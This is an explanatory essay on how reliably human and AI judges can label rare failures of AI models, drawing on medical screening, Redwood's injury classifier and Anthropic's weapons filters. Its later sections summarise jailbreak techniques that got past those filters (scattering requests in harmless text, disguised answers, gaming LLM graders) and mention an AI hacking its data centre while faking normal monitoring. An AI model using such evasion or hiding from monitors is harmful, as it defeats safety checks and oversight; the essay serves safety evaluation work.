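Suppose two judges are each right 90 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 81 per cent of cases and both wrong on 1 per cent, a total of 82 per cent. If the observed total is 91 per cent, κ is 0.5, and they are both wrong on 5.5 per cent of cases instead of 1 per cent.

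*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) reports an average kappa of 0.489 between pairs of people, with a range of 0.150 to 0.812, for ten people who did a visual task. When judges are about equally accurate, kappa equals the correlation in the *Odds Law* formula, so at the average value even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about two independent ones. The task was hard, with people right on only 59 to 84 per cent of items, and the correlation may differ when people judge text. AI models can share errors too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent of the time.

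People can also make one kind of error more often than another. In *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation*, Blushtein-Livnon, Svoray and Dorman (2024) asked 24 students to find small solar panels in aerial photographs. Under every condition, the students overlooked more panels than they falsely reported, and they did worse where panels were scarce. Prior experience made no significant difference. Failures in a well-trained model's outputs would be far scarcer than the panels were, and that scarcity would affect every judge on a project.

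### What a disagreement rate can show

Every disagreement between two judges contains exactly one wrong label, so:

share of cases both get wrong = label error rate − half the disagreement rate

If two judges have the same error rate *e* and their errors have a correlation of γ, their disagreement rate is 2*e*(1 − *e*)(1 − γ). A developer who knows only the disagreement rate must therefore assume a value of γ to calculate *e*. Redwood reported disagreement rates of 0.391 per cent on ordinary passages and 10.2 per cent on adversarial ones. Every row in this table is consistent with both rates.

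| Assumed correlation | Ordinary: label error rate | Ordinary: both wrong, per million | Adversarial: label error rate | Adversarial: both wrong, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20% | 4 | 5.4% | 2,900 |
| 0.1 | 0.22% | 220 | 6.0% | 9,300 |
| 0.49 | 0.38% | 1,900 | 11.3% | 62,000 |

On ordinary passages, the label error rate barely doubles from the first row to the last, but the rate of shared errors rises almost 500-fold. (If the adversarial disagreement rate was really 22.2 per cent, as the listed passages suggest, the first row would give a label error rate of 12.7 per cent there, with both judges wrong on about 16,000 passages per million.)

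Two labellers' errors can have a correlation as high as 0.49 even if the labellers don't share misconceptions. If they were effectively guessing on 782 of the ordinary passages and made no mistakes on the rest, they would disagree on about 391, the number Redwood observed, and both would be wrong on about 195. Nearly all the ordinary passages were plainly harmless, so the errors were probably concentrated on a few of them, which makes the first row the least plausible.

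Shared misconceptions would add further label errors without changing the disagreement rate. If every labeller had overlooked an implied death in another 100 passages, Redwood would still have counted 391 disagreements.

A developer cannot easily check whether judges' errors are independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming software failures are independent when failure rates are very low, and the same problem arises with judges. If two judges each err once in a thousand cases and their errors are independent, they will both err on the same case once in a million. Confirming this directly would take about 3 million cases with known answers, as many as the developer would need to test the model itself with a perfect judge.

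### Estimating accuracy without known answers

With three or more judges, statisticians can estimate how often each one is wrong without knowing any of the right answers. Dawid and Skene proposed a way to do this in 1979. Models like theirs are called latent-class models because they treat the true answer as a hidden category and each label as an imperfect measurement of it.

A simple case shows how this works. Suppose each judge makes misses and false alarms at the same rate, judges err independently, and each is right more than half the time. If judges A and B have error rates *a* and *b* and disagree at a rate *D*, then:

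1 − 2*D* = (1 − 2*a*) × (1 − 2*b*)

With three judges, the disagreement rates of the three pairs give three equations for the three unknown error rates. If A disagrees with B and with C on 10 per cent of cases, but B and C disagree on only 5 per cent, the equations give an error rate of 7.8 per cent for A and 2.6 per cent for each of the other two. A's estimated rate is higher because A is more often in the minority.

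This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the judges' errors are independent. Suppose that A is a perfect judge, while B and C both miss the same implied deaths, which make up 5 per cent of cases. A disagrees with each of them 5 per cent of the time, and they never disagree with each other. The equations then give A an error rate of 5 per cent and the other two an error rate of zero, the reverse of their true error rates. Collecting more labels would make these estimates more precise but would not correct them.

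In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez asked seven language models to judge 250 answers ten times each under three sets of instructions, then compared their estimates with human labels. On the half of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten judgments from one model gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent judgments.

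A standard latent-class model underestimated the total error rate (misses plus false alarms) in all 42 combinations of model, instructions and question set. Its 95 per cent interval for the rate of wrongly accepted answers never contained the value calculated from human labels. The judges usually gave the same verdict all ten times, and a method that assumes independence can fit such consistency only by treating the judges as accurate.

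Zhang and Martinez propose a beta-binomial model, in which each case has its own probability of acceptance. These probabilities follow a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1, and one extra parameter describes how strongly judgments of the same case are correlated. The model generally needs at least five judgments per case instead of three. On the balanced questions, its 95 per cent intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers contained the reference value 90 per cent of the time.

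The new model assumes that judges accept good answers more often than bad ones, and it ranked the answers in the wrong order in the seven combinations where this was false. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, it still underestimated the total error rate by 0.19, when the true rate was 0.25. At that correlation, majority voting over ten judgments was 86.5 per cent accurate, no better than a single judgment. With independent errors, it was 99.6 per cent accurate.

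These were repeated answers from one AI model, which are probably more alike than answers from different people. But a developer who used the method on human labels would still have to estimate the number of unanimous mistakes from the pattern of votes on other cases. That estimate could correct an error rate of several per cent. At an error rate of one in a million, it would depend almost entirely on whether the assumed curve was right in its extreme tail.

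### Counting any vote for failure

A majority vote treats misses and false alarms alike. If misses are much worse, a developer can instead label an output a failure whenever any judge flags it. Swedish State Railways used a similar rule in the Gothenburg area, where two programs controlled the signals and any disagreement between them turned the lights red. A red light delays a train, but a wrong green light could cause a collision.

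If each judge independently misses a share *m* of failures and wrongly flags a share *f* of acceptable outputs, then a share *m*ⁿ of failures is missed by all *n* judges, and a share 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ of acceptable outputs is wrongly flagged by at least one. The table assumes *m* is 10 per cent and *f* is 1 per cent.

| Rule for labelling an output a failure | Failures missed | Acceptable outputs flagged |
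|---|---|---|
| One judge flags it | 10% | 1% |
| At least two of three flag it | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| Any of three flags it | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| Any of six flags it | 0.0001% | 5.9% |
| All three flag it | 27.1% | 0.0001% |

If one judge's flag is enough to mark an output as a failure, six judges would miss only one failure in a million. Majority voting would require 23 judges to achieve this. But the six judges would wrongly flag almost six times as many acceptable outputs as one judge would. In training, those false alarms teach the model to avoid acceptable outputs. In a test of 3 million outputs, someone would have to re-examine about 176,000 flags, compared with 30,000 for one judge.

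The any-vote rule also catches some failures that most judges miss. If 60 per cent of judges miss a failure, a majority vote among six or more judges will usually miss it too, but the chance that all six judges in a panel miss it is 4.7 per cent. The rule becomes impractical when very few people would notice the failure. If only one judge in a hundred would notice it, a developer would need about 300 judges to have a 95 per cent chance of catching it. If each judge had an independent false alarm rate of 1 per cent, those 300 judges would also flag 95 per cent of the acceptable outputs.

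## Does sending doubtful cases to better judges help?

A developer can save its best judges for the doubtful cases instead of asking several equally good judges about every case. In this procedure, called escalation, a first judge labels every output, and a small share, selected by some trigger, goes to a slower or more expert judge, whose verdict is final. Redwood did this with its test passages by having a trusted auditor settle the disagreements between two labellers.

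The trigger determines which mistakes the expert gets a chance to correct.

| Trigger | Errors that reach the expert | Errors that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges disagree | Those that only one judge makes | Those that both make |
| The judge answers "Unsure" | Those on cases the judge finds difficult | Confident ones |
| The judge flags a failure | False alarms | All misses |
| The label clashes with a classifier's score | Those that the classifier does not share | Those that it does |

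If two labellers confidently pass Redwood's passage about the father in the afterlife, and the classifier also scores it as safe, none of the four triggers will send it to an expert. Using several triggers together lets fewer errors through, but one that every judge makes confidently can still get past them all.

Judges' doubts are only a partial guide to their errors. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, examiners' failures to match two prints from the same finger were associated with how difficult they found the comparison, but their difficulty ratings did not predict well which of these errors they would repeat months later. Ziegler and colleagues counted every "Unsure" label in their training data as an injury, which took no expert time but produced some false alarms.

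German radiologists have used a classifier's score to prompt a second look at some mammograms (breast X-rays). Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 260,739 women whose mammograms were read by two radiologists, at least one of them using AI software. If a radiologist using the software judged a mammogram normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. The alert appeared for 2,233 women. Radiologists accepted it for 1,077 of them, of whom 204 had cancer. That is 12 per cent of the cancers found in the group, though the other radiologist might have caught some of them anyway.

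Radiologists also found 20 cancers in mammograms that the software had tagged as normal. These counts leave out any cancer that both the radiologists and the software missed. The tags may also have made radiologists look less carefully, since they typically spent 16 seconds on a mammogram tagged as normal and 30 seconds on one with no tag. But the tagged mammograms were probably easier to read, so the difference is not clear evidence of carelessness.

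### One million outputs in two stages

Suppose a model produces a million outputs without a failure, and the first judges wrongly flag 1 per cent of them. Experts then examine 10,000 outputs instead of a million. If they wrongly uphold 0.1 per cent of the flags, ten false alarms remain. The model appears to fail once in 100,000 outputs, ten times the target rate of one in a million.

A third stage would have only ten cases to examine, so a panel could spend a day on each. It would have to dismiss nine of them to bring the apparent failure rate down to the target. The panel would have to be much more accurate if the test allowed no confirmed failures. By the rule of three, such a test needs about 3 million outputs, so the experts would pass about 30 false alarms to the panel. If the panel wrongly upheld 1 per cent of these, a perfect model would fail the test 26 per cent of the time. To reduce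 that to 5 per cent, the panel could wrongly uphold no more than about one false alarm in 600. This would be difficult, because each case would already have misled both a first judge and an expert.

Every extra stage also adds a chance of dismissing a real failure. If the first judges catch 90 per cent of failures, and the experts and the panel each uphold 90 per cent of those that reach them, the whole procedure confirms only 73 per cent. A larger sample can make up for these losses if they are random.

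### Checking the outputs that nobody flagged

The remaining 990,000 outputs never reach an expert. Showing that the rate of hidden failures is no more than one in a million would take about 3 million expert labels, as many as if experts did the whole test. If an expert's label cost $10, checking the flags from a test of 3 million outputs to remove false alarms would cost $300,000, and checking the rest to find misses would cost almost $30 million.

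The check on unflagged outputs also produces false alarms. *Error Rates in Cervical Cytological Screening Tests* describes how a Manchester hospital retested a sample of women three months after a negative smear to estimate how many abnormalities its laboratory had missed. The estimate is useful only if false positives in the retest are rare enough to ignore. If experts wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of 3 million good outputs, they would report 3,000 missed errors that did not exist, and someone would have to examine those too.

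Medical audits of this kind have been far smaller. For *Annual Papanicolaou screening for 5 years among human papillomavirus-negative women*, researchers randomly chose 605 women who had tested negative on both a smear and a test for the virus that causes most cervical cancer. About five years after joining the study, 296 of them agreed to a detailed examination, and none had a serious precancerous change or cancer. By the rule of three, the rate is below about 1 per cent, if the women who agreed were similar to those who did not. *Inclusion of HPV testing in routine cervical cancer screening* describes a similar check on 250 women, which was too few to show a rate below 1.2 per cent.

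A sample like this gives an estimate of the number of misses, but it corrects only the ones it includes. Cervical screening laboratories in Wales instead gave every negative slide a quick second look. According to *Technological advances*, experts recommended a 60-second review of all negative slides over a full-speed review of 10 per cent of them, because it was as sensitive in preventing false negatives. A full review of one slide in ten can find only about a tenth of the misses, so a quick review of every slide will find more if it catches one miss in five. Spending a minute on each of the 990,000 unflagged outputs would take one person 16,500 hours, or about nine years of full-time work. The reviewer would still overlook any failure that takes longer than a minute to recognise.

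### Using a risk score to choose what to check

The check costs less if the developer knows where hidden failures are likely to be. Suppose a classifier scores every output that the judges accepted, and experts read a random sample from the riskiest 1 per cent. If they find no failures, the number of labels they need to limit the overall rate of hidden failures to one in a million is:

labels needed = 3 million × share of outputs in the risky group / share of hidden failures in the risky group

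| Share of hidden failures in the riskiest 1% of outputs | Expert labels needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 33,000 |
| 50% | 60,000 |
| 10% | 300,000 |
| 1% | 3 million |

In the last row the score is useless, because the risky group contains no more than its proportional share of the hidden failures. A developer who finds nothing in the risky group cannot tell which row applies, because experts would find nothing there either if the model had no hidden failures or if the classifier had rated them all as safe. The value of expert review depends on how well the score picks out the failures that judges miss, and a classifier trained on those judges' labels may miss the same ones.

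Breast screening gives some idea of how informative a score can be. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated an AI system from Google on 115,973 mammograms. The system wrongly flagged 5.7 per cent of the cases without cancer and correctly flagged 25 per cent of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. A score that performed as well on hidden failures would reduce the 3 million expert labels to about 700,000. The system may have detected more than 25 per cent of the readers' real mistakes, because some interval cancers are not yet visible at screening.

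A developer who does not want to rely on the score can also sample the low-risk outputs. Choi and colleagues grouped a model's answers by its stated confidence, checked a random sample from each group, and weighted the results by group size. This estimate is unbiased even if the model's stated confidence is badly wrong, but its precision depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. With 200 human labels, their estimate of GPT-5.5's accuracy was typically off by 4.56 percentage points when they checked equal numbers from each group, and by 2.46 points when they sampled in proportion to group size. A simple random sample of 200 answers would typically be off by about 2.8 points, so proportional sampling from the confidence groups needed about a fifth fewer labels for the same precision.

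When failures are very rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the low-risk group. Suppose experts read all 9,900 of the riskiest unflagged outputs and 1,000 of the other 980,100. One failure among the 1,000 would imply about 980 in the whole low-risk group. If they found none, the group could still contain as many as 2,900.

### What arbitration achieves in breast screening

Breast screening is a good test of escalation because undetected cancers are usually found later. In England, two readers examine each mammogram, and a third reader or a group arbitrates when they disagree about whether to recall the woman for further tests. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) analysed results for 805,206 women. The first reader alone would have recalled 4.76 per cent of them. Recalling everyone whom either reader flagged would have raised this to 6.19 per cent, but arbitration reduced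 it to 4.08 per cent. Compared with the first reader alone, the full procedure found about 10 per cent more cancers and recalled about 19 per cent fewer women in whom further tests found no cancer.

Those figures include only cancers found at that screening. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) also counts later diagnoses, for 401,682 women from the same trial whose two readers worked independently. Its counts give error rates before and after arbitration. Here "with cancer" means that a woman was diagnosed at that screening, at the next one, or in between.

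| | First reader alone | Two readers and arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms: recalls among women without cancer | 4.3% | About 3.1% |
| Misses: women with cancer but no recall | 48.8% | 42.7% to 48.4% |

The miss rate after arbitration is a range because the published counts do not show how many women with a later diagnosis had been recalled the first time. False alarms fell by more than a quarter, and misses by an eighth at most. Neither reader had flagged 2,925 of the 6,856 women with cancer, so those women's mammograms never went to arbitration. Many of these tumours were probably invisible or did not yet exist, because the next screening was normally three years later, so the readers' true miss rate is well below the figures in the table.

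Norway's programme sends a mammogram to a consensus discussion if either reader flags it. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, studied 487,118 women, 911 of whom developed an interval cancer within two years. Both readers had passed the mammograms of 735 of the 911. In another 117 cases, at least one reader had raised a concern, but the consensus discussion dismissed it. The other 59 had been recalled and then cleared by further tests.

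Martiniussen and colleagues cite reviews in which 20 to 25 per cent of interval cancers were visible on the earlier mammogram. If that applies here, both readers overlooked a visible cancer in roughly 150 to 180 of the 735 cases. Consensus discussions also led to mistakes, but rarely. Of the 30,242 mammograms dismissed at consensus, 1.3 per cent were from women who were diagnosed with cancer by the next screening.

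Without arbitration, a second reader finds more cancers but also adds false alarms. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms from a programme that recalled every woman either reader flagged. Per 1,000 screenings, the second reader raised the number of cancers found from 6.2 to 7.0 and the number of false alarms from 23.4 to 28.7.

Arbitration can lead to more recalls than single reading. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, single readers recalled only 1.24 per cent of women and found 63.9 per cent of cancers. Pairs who discussed their disagreements would have recalled 1.36 per cent of women and found 68.6 per cent of cancers.

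Fingerprint examiners seem to gain more from a second opinion. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* reports that examiners failed to identify 8.8 per cent of matching prints, and estimates that a second examiner, working independently, would contradict 81 per cent of these errors. If a reviewer settled every disagreement correctly, the miss rate would fall to about 1.7 per cent. NIJ's *How Reliable Are Latent Fingerprint Examiners?* (2015) reports that after independent review, examiners in Miami-Dade made no false identifications but still missed 3 per cent of matches. These are useful improvements, but the remaining miss rates are more than ten thousand times one in a million.

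### Hiding the first verdict

Disagreement between two judges is a good trigger for arbitration only if the second judge decides independently. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared second readers of mammograms in England who could see the first reader's decision with those who could not. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman, the second disagreed 38.6 per cent of the time if the decision was hidden and 33.0 per cent if it was visible. More of the first reader's false alarms therefore bypassed arbitration when the decision was visible. When the first reader had judged the mammogram normal, seeing the decision made almost no difference. Most centres either always hid the first decision or never did, so other differences between centres may explain part of the effect.

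Knowing the first judge's conclusion can have a much larger effect. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* describes a European study of firearms examiners in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner did not know the first one's conclusion. The difference was even greater when the first examiner was more senior than the second.

An expert who receives only flagged outputs knows that someone has called each one a failure, even if the label is hidden. A developer can avoid this by mixing in outputs that nobody flagged.

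### Measuring the experts' mistakes

The developer accepts the last judge's verdict only because there is nobody better to ask. If two experts disagree, a third can break the tie but may also be wrong. Sometimes the experts agree about what a passage means but disagree about whether it counts as an injury, and more expertise will not resolve that disagreement.

Later events can provide a check on the output that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of it. In *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports*, Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski (2023) matched Polish screening records with the national cancer registry to find negative smears from women who developed cervical cancer within 42 months. They mixed each of these slides with two others and had three pathologists with 30 years of experience reread them all without knowing which was which. The rereading was meant to show whether each negative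 smear contained abnormal cells that someone had overlooked.

A smaller review, *Poor Cervical Cancer Screening Attendance and False Negatives*, covers 61 negative smears from women who later had cervical cancer. On a second reading, 43 were still negative, 16 were abnormal and two were unusable. The 43 may have shown nothing abnormal, in which case the original readers made no mistake. But a developer would have to count a program as a failure if it contained a flaw that later caused a disaster, even if no expert could have spotted the flaw.

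Later events are of limited use for failures that must never happen, because the developer learns about the mistake only after the harm. The developer can learn sooner by planting known failures among the cases. At least two Welsh laboratories did this, adding slides they knew to be positive to those awaiting a quick review. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* reports a test in which 173 examiners made 8,640 comparisons with known answers. They missed 2.87 per cent of the matches between bullets (95% interval 1.89 to 4.26), and about 80 per cent of the examiners made no errors on bullets. A developer could use a test like this to decide who should have the final say.

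An expert would have to catch 3,000 planted failures in a row to show a miss rate below one in a thousand. A test as short as Redwood's ten-passage check on its labellers cannot measure an error rate, because a labeller with a 10 per cent error rate would still get all ten right 35 per cent of the time.

Planted failures can also reveal systematic misses if their writers know something that the experts do not. For example, a writer can decide that a character has swallowed poison, hide the evidence in the text, and see whether any expert finds it. But writers can only plant types of failure they have thought of, and the experts may also be missing others that nobody has considered.

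## Does changing the definition of failure help?

A better judge cannot settle a case that the rules leave open. If a story's only description of Logan is that he "didn't look so good", even an expert cannot tell whether he was hurt or drunk. The developer can instead change the rules so that fewer cases are in doubt, or so that a wrong answer in a doubtful case does no harm.

### Vague rules and overlooked facts

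Some labels are wrong because the rule is too vague to settle the case, so the labeller has to guess which answer the developer wants. Others are wrong because the rule does settle the case but the labeller misses the deciding fact. A developer can usually tell which has happened by pointing out the relevant facts and seeing whether the labeller changes the label. For example, a labeller who passed Redwood's sentence about the father in the afterlife will change the label on hearing that the father must have died. Pointing out facts won't help a labeller who hesitates over Logan, because they have already noticed all the relevant ones.

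A more precise rule reduces vagueness. For example, a rule that a character who looks unwell counts as injured would settle Logan's case. But a labeller who overlooks the father's death would still overlook it.

Making a rule more precise can also make labels look better than they are. Suppose two labellers judge 10,000 passages. The rule is vague on 160 of them, where each labeller guesses, and another 20 contain an injury that both overlook. Each labeller is wrong on about 100 passages, and the two disagree on about 80. If a new rule settles all the vague cases, the disagreements disappear, but both labellers are still wrong on the 20 passages with an overlooked injury. A developer who tracked only the disagreement rate would think the labels were perfect when one in 500 was wrong.

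### How Redwood defined an injury

Redwood's labellers had to answer yes if, on the most natural reading, the new sentence introduced an injury to a living person or animal. They also had to answer yes if it revealed that an injury already mentioned was worse than a reader would have expected. The injury had to have begun by the end of the sentence and be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death counted as injuries. Ziegler and colleagues also gave the labellers examples and rulings on edge cases.

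This definition is fairly precise, but it covers a lot. An injury can be new to the reader even if it happened years ago, so a passing reference to someone who has died may count. Labellers also had to decide which interpretation was most natural and how bad an injury they would have expected, and careful readers can disagree on both.

The contractors who attacked the classifier drifted towards such cases because they had to lower a passage's score without removing the injury. Their own label was supposed to "still clearly be a Yes", but the software enforced only the score requirement.

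In one passage, a woman needs several attempts to cut an enemy's throat, then tells a companion "you made it look so damned easy yesterday", which suggests that he cut someone else's throat the day before. In another, a man's pregnant partner texts him "how she had lost it". A labeller has to infer a miscarriage, which is easy to overlook, and then decide whether the rules count it as an injury.

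The test sets had no "Unsure" option, which added to the problem. In training, the team had counted "Unsure" as a yes. Ziegler and colleagues report that without this option, labellers answered yes for many borderline attacks, and each yes counted as a failure of the classifier that had accepted the attack.

Treating doubtful cases as injuries is sensible in training because it makes the filter more cautious. In a test, the same rule penalises the filter for accepting sentences that people cannot classify consistently either. With an "Unsure" option, Redwood could have counted clear and doubtful failures separately.

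### A narrow core inside a wider line

Ziegler told Filan that he wished the project had used two definitions of catastrophe. The true category would be narrow, and in training the team would "draw some wider circle around it" to leave a safety margin. For example, the narrow definition might include only explicit wounds and deaths, while the wider one also included hints and threats. Labellers would judge training passages by the wider definition, and the final test would count only failures under the narrow one.

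Logan's case would then lie near the outer line, where either answer is safe. The model would either learn to allow something that was never a catastrophe or lose one harmless sentence. A label error would let a real catastrophe through only if the labeller placed an explicit stabbing outside the wider category, and a vague rule would not lead anyone to do that.

A labeller could still make this error through oversight. Someone who fails to notice that the father is dead sees only a man smiling at his daughter, which is outside both categories. A wider definition of failure reduces such oversights only if it depends on something easier to notice than the failure itself. A rule against any scene in the afterlife would catch this passage, because the text states that the daughter is there and the labeller would no longer need to work out what had happened to her father. But the rule would also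 exclude many harmless scenes.

Redwood Research suggested narrowing the definition of failure so that an injury would count only if the new sentence described it vividly. Most borderline cases would then be acceptable. So would most injuries that readers overlook, because an injury that is easy to miss is not vividly described. Whether a developer can accept this depends on the purpose of the rule. If the aim is to spare readers descriptions of violence, an injury that nobody notices does little harm. But a security flaw in a computer program does the same damage whether or not a reviewer sees it, so excluding hidden flaws from the definition would not reduce the harm.

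Redwood made the proposal for a different reason. Its classifier could fail simply by not understanding a passage, and although a larger model would make fewer such mistakes, the team would learn little about alignment from using one. The team therefore also suggested training the generator to avoid injuries. A generator too weak to describe an injury vividly would almost never fail, and one strong enough to do so should have the knowledge needed to learn to avoid such descriptions.

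Ziegler is more worried about failures that take skill, such as an AI system that hacks the data centre it runs in and makes the monitoring look normal. He told Filan that even under a narrow definition of injury, failures would not be deliberate in that way. The proposal would give cleaner labels, but a low failure rate under it would be only indirect evidence about the catastrophes he has in mind.

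### The price of a strict cut-off

A strict cut-off like Redwood's also creates a margin, without any relabelling. The final filter discarded any sentence with a score above 0.18 per cent. To choose the cut-off, the team asked people which of two continuations was better, counting a tie as half a win for each. A filter that did not affect quality would win 50 per cent of comparisons against the unfiltered generator. The team chose the strictest cut-off at which it was still confident that the filtered generator would win at least 48 per cent.

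It then checked the result on 5,000 openings. Sentences that passed the final filter won 49.4 per cent of comparisons, with a margin of error of 0.7 points, although the filter rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. For example, all four classifiers wrongly rejected a sentence about a cracked mirror.

The average understates the filter's drawbacks in violent scenes. For some openings, the filter rejected all 100 attempts. The baseline filter did this for an opening that ended with "He died in my arms". The comparison covered only one sentence at a time, and Ziegler expected that a longer story written entirely with the filter would "get kind of boring at some point".

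Redwood could use such a strict cut-off because a story can continue in many ways. If a filter rejects a quarter of good outputs at random, it will reject all of ten good outputs only about once in a million times, but it will reject a single good output one time in four. Filan contrasted storytelling with the game of Go, in which a player must keep to a narrow range of moves to win. Ziegler agreed, and guessed that such a strict filter would significantly reduce performance on tasks of that kind. Ziegler and colleagues also wanted further tests before assuming that their result would hold for other kinds of text.

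In practice, filters don't reject answers at random, which can make the loss of correct answers even greater. A filter that rejects one correct answer to a question about toxic chemicals will probably reject all the others.

### Filters for chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has built filters around a much narrower category than injury. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers that check users' requests and the model's answers. Both learn their category from written rules, called a constitution.

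In the version for chemical weapons, the forbidden topics include acquiring, producing and weaponising any chemical on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Because the treaty already lists these chemicals, nobody has to judge whether a substance is dangerous enough to count. A second set of rules gives examples of what the filters should allow, such as school chemistry and the chemistry of cooking. It also includes making a bomb and hacking into a hospital, which are harmful but belong to other categories. Training on examples of allowed topics improved the classifiers' detection of attacks by more than 40 per cent.

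A language model wrote examples to fit the rules, so these labels did not depend on people interpreting each text. The team still left one set of automatically generated attacks out of the training data because the supposedly benign ones were too similar to the forbidden topics and made the labels noisier.

The filters also have a wide margin, and its boundary depends on features that are easy to notice. The request classifier's instructions are to flag any conversation that it cannot understand at all, and any attempt to teach the model a cipher, whatever the cipher conceals. The classifier can therefore block a message without decoding it, but it may also block someone who wants help with a harmless puzzle.

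*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later version that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The number of extra refusals the classifiers cause has varied greatly between versions and topics.

| Version | Requests tested | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype, all four kinds of weapon | Claude users' conversations | About 44% |
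| 2025 improved version, same kinds of weapon | Claude users' conversations | About 1.7% |
| 2025 version for chemical weapons only | Claude users' conversations | 0.38% more than without the filters |
| The same | Ordinary users' chemistry conversations | 3.4% more than without the filters |
| The same | Very difficult chemistry exam questions | 26% |
| 2026 version, all four kinds of weapon | Claude users' conversations, December 2025 | 0.05% |

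The largest fall came from better training, a longer list of allowed topics and new cut-offs, without narrowing the forbidden category to chemical weapons. The classifiers refused 26 per cent of difficult chemistry questions, which suggests that a precise category does not prevent errors. Sharma and colleagues attribute these refusals mainly to the classifiers' limited grasp of technical material, because larger classifiers generally refused fewer of these questions while detecting the same share of attacks.

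The 2026 version makes a wide margin less disruptive because crossing the outer line leads to a second check instead of an automatic refusal. A classifier that uses very little computing time reads every exchange and passes about 5.5 per cent of them to a more capable classifier, which takes part in the decision to refuse. A false alarm at the first stage therefore uses some extra computing time but doesn't by itself cause a refusal. However, if the first classifier misses an exchange it should have flagged, the more capable one never checks it.

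### What counts as a breach of these filters

Anthropic's tests also use a narrow definition of failure. The team mainly looked for universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a field. For the 2025 prototype, it invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and about 183 actively took part. An answer counted if it contained at least half the relevant detail an unprotected model would give.

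None of the 113 submitted reports succeeded on all ten questions, but more than 30 succeeded on the easiest question and at least four succeeded on each of the others. The test therefore found many failures of the prototype if a single detailed answer counts as a failure, but none if only a universal jailbreak counts.

Sharma and colleagues justify the narrower definition by pointing out that making a weapon takes many steps, and a non-expert needs reliable help with nearly all of them. They illustrate this with a 50-step process in which the filters leave an attacker with full details on 60 per cent of steps and half the detail on the rest. They assume a 95 per cent chance of completing a step with full details and a 50 per cent chance with half. Under these assumptions, the filters reduce the attacker's chance of finishing by about five orders of magnitude. They treat the steps as independent,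 although they accept that people could recover from some mistakes by asking more questions. The calculation also does not apply to harms that need only one answer.

The 2026 test used eight questions, and a "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five. Testers found one such vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts against the new system, whereas they had found 13 in 695,000 attempts against a system of the 2025 design. The earlier rate is almost four times the new one, but if the two systems were equally vulnerable, chance alone would favour the new one this strongly about 15 per cent of the time.

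A rate of one in 198,000 is also hard to compare with a target of one failure in a million outputs. The attempts came from people trying to break the system, many of whom presumably tried variations on the same idea. Each success required at least six harmful answers. The rate could be far lower among ordinary users and far higher for an attacker who reuses a working method.

Deciding whether an answer is detailed enough to be dangerous is still a vague judgment. In both tests, language models graded the answers against lists of expected details. Sharma and colleagues found that this method did not reliably separate general knowledge from instructions someone could act on, which could produce both misses and false alarms. Many of the most successful reports exploited the grading, either by rewording the question until it was nearly innocent or by obtaining very long answers that happened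 to mention enough of the expected details.

### Harms that the definition leaves out

A filter for chemical weapons is supposed to let a question about bombs through, so its failure rate doesn't measure how often the model helps with bombs. A developer can write rules for more categories, and Sharma and colleagues designed their method to make this quick. But to keep the total below one failure in a million outputs across ten categories, the average rate per category must be below one in ten million. Wrong refusals can also add up. If each filter wrongly refused a different 0.05 per cent of requests, ten of them would refuse 0.5 per cent. And developers can only write rules for categories that someone has thought of.

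Narrowing a definition can lower the measured failure rate without making the model any safer. The four failures that Redwood's classifiers let through on ordinary stories were all indirect, so the "vividly described" rule would have cut the count to zero with the same classifiers. But the passage about the exploding eyes, which also got past the strict cut-off, is a failure under either definition. The cut-off provided no margin there because the score measured what the classifier had learned to flag, which can be very different from how close a passage is to a real injury.

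This objection is weaker when the narrow category is itself the feared harm, as with chemical weapons, and when skilled people have tried to cause it. Even then, preventing failures in the category may be harder than defining it. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried to stop a model from helping with just one task, making a bomb. Safety training, adversarial training and separate classifiers for requests and answers were all inadequate. The team's own classifier did better but still failed in some circumstances.

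Anthropic had a similar experience with an intermediate version of its filters. In the paid testing programme, no single attack obtained detailed answers to every question. Experts outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks, though Cunningham and colleagues note that this took substantial effort and automated tools.

An exchange can also be harmful when no single part of it meets the definition of failure. Attackers evaded the 2025 design by scattering a request through harmless text or having the model disguise its answer. A judge who saw only the disguised answer might label it acceptable, and would be right under a rule that covers only answers. The remedy is to apply the rule to the request and the answer together.

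Cunningham and colleagues did this by replacing the two classifiers with one that reads the whole exchange. High-risk vulnerabilities per attempt fell by about half, although the new figure is based on only two successful attacks. The single classifier initially needed about 50 per cent more compute than the pair, but the 2026 version uses far less than either earlier design.

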